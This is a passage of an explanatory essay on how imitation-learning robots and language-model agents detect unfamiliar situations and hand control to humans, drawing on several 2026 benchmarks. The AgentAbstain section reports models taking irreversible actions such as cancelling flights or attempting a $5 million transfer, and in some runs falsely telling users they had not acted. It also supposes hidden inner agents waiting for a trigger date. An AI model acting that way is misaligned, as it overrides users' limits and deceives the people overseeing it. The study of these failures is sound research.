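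| Task and change | Gap closed | Runs stopped in the familiar environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber, harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway, harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders, harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker, motors at 40% strength | 51% | 1.6% |

These scores don't count how much of the work the expert did, so an imitator that handed over to the expert immediately in every changed run would close the whole gap.

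SeqRejectron's careful choice of validators made a clear difference only on the pendulum task. With stops limited to 5% of familiar runs, a random committee left 27% of the gap open, while SeqRejectron left 0.2%. On the other tasks, simpler rules based on disagreement did about as well.

How the candidate networks were trained mattered more. Validators that were copies of the imitator, trained on resampled versions of the same demonstrations, closed only 16% of the gap for the walker. Validators also trained to disagree with the imitator in the new situations closed 51%. In one version of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every recorded situation. All the copies learned to do the same, so they never disagreed and never stopped.

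Cohen and colleagues had the same worry about approximating their pessimistic imitator with a group of networks. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the group covers every important explanation of the data. Networks with the same design and training data also share an inductive bias, and may all rely on the same wrong cue. If each contained an inner agent waiting for the same date, the networks would agree until then, and the imitator would not ask for help in time.

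Some changes are hard to detect, even for good validators. Handovers closed none of the walker's gap after a single shove at the start of a run, because the later situations looked much like the familiar ones. Handovers closed only 11% to 14% of the gap when the motors ran at 60% strength or when there was wind.

### Warning systems on real robots

Another approach is to train a separate detector to predict when a robot is about to fail. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on robots that learn from human demonstrations and follow written instructions. An older detector, SAFE, turns the activity inside the robot's neural network into a risk score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers set the threshold by *conformal prediction*. They record the scores of successful runs and pick a threshold that only a chosen fraction of those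 runs exceeds. The false alarm rate then stays near that fraction, as long as new runs resemble the old ones.

This condition fails when the situation is unfamiliar. The researchers measured detectors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. In tests on a real robot with new objects, clutter and different lighting, the SAFE detector scored 0.41 with a system called π0. Adding deliberately altered scenes and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold raised the score to 0.54.

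A detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed, but it would have been useless because the robot would never finish a task. On a second system, π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.75 for SAFE and 0.77 for always predicting failure. The altered scenes help only if developers can guess roughly what kind of change the robot will face.

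Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, distinguish between a robot that doesn't know what someone wants and one that can't do it. Their system predicts the results of several possible actions, and a model that processes images and text compares them with the instruction. Conformal prediction then produces a shortlist that should contain the right option with a chosen probability. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a question such as which hole the block should go in. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and learns from their correction. In ambiguous situations, they report a 30% improvement over earlier methods that relied on the model's confidence without adjusting it. A system like this might have kept the robot mechanic from starting a brake repair it couldn't finish.

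### Language models that should have stopped

The language models in the following tests have been through reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so imitation alone may not explain their failures.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, which made it right to go ahead in one and wrong in the other. For example, a file might be labelled as the 2024 version while the official register listed 2025. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted, but held back in only 59.1% of those where they should have held back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so later models may do better.

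Models were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only called for a report. Several cancelled a flight before checking whether they could rebook it. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. In 2.6% of the runs where a model should have held back, it took the action and then told the user that it hadn't. In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged partway through a task, the model went ahead after receiving the relevant information. Better detection of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't have been enough to prevent these failures.

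Giving models a way to ask for help doesn't solve the problem either. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five necessary facts from each of 300 software and database tasks. The models could get each fact from a simulated human by asking the right question. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts, and 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. On software tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 67.3% to 1.3%.

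A model that asks about everything isn't much help, because answering so many questions can be as much work for a person as doing the task. Trinh and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to ask only necessary, well-targeted questions. The model got better at asking and solved more tasks, including in a kind of work it hadn't trained on. Models seem able to learn when to ask, though imitation may not be the best way to teach them.

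### When nobody can answer in time

SeqRejectron's handover guarantee assumes that the expert can take over at any moment and without penalty. If a driver needs five seconds to look up and understand the road, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres before the driver takes over. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over late led to worse results than never handing over. SeqRejectron also limits how often the imitator stops in familiar conditions, but not in new ones. A large change in conditions could make it stop in nearly every run.

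Stopping can also cause harm. A robot that stops after removing the old brakes leaves the car unusable, and an assistant that stops after cancelling a flight leaves the traveller stranded. These systems need to check that they can finish before they take a step they can't undo, or have a safe way to stop at each stage. An expense claim can wait until Monday, so the system that imitates the clerk can safely stop to ask about far more cases than a self-driving car can.

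If no person is available, the imitator could ask a more capable model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a weaker model that keeps estimating its own chance of success and hands the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit is large enough. The scheme works only if those estimates are accurate, and most of the evidence for it comes from simulation. The stronger model may also have the same blind spots, and it isn't the person the imitator was meant to copy.

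A robot could instead adapt by itself. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (Yoon and Seo, 2026) proposes a method in which a robot that detects an unfamiliar situation continues training on its own recent actions, giving more weight to those that look expert. This worked better than the paper's comparison methods in simulated control tasks with added noise. But the standard for what looks expert comes from the old demonstrations, so the method could reinforce the wrong behaviour in a situation where the human would have done something new.

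Even if the clerk answers immediately, asking doesn't help with a claim that the clerk would get wrong.
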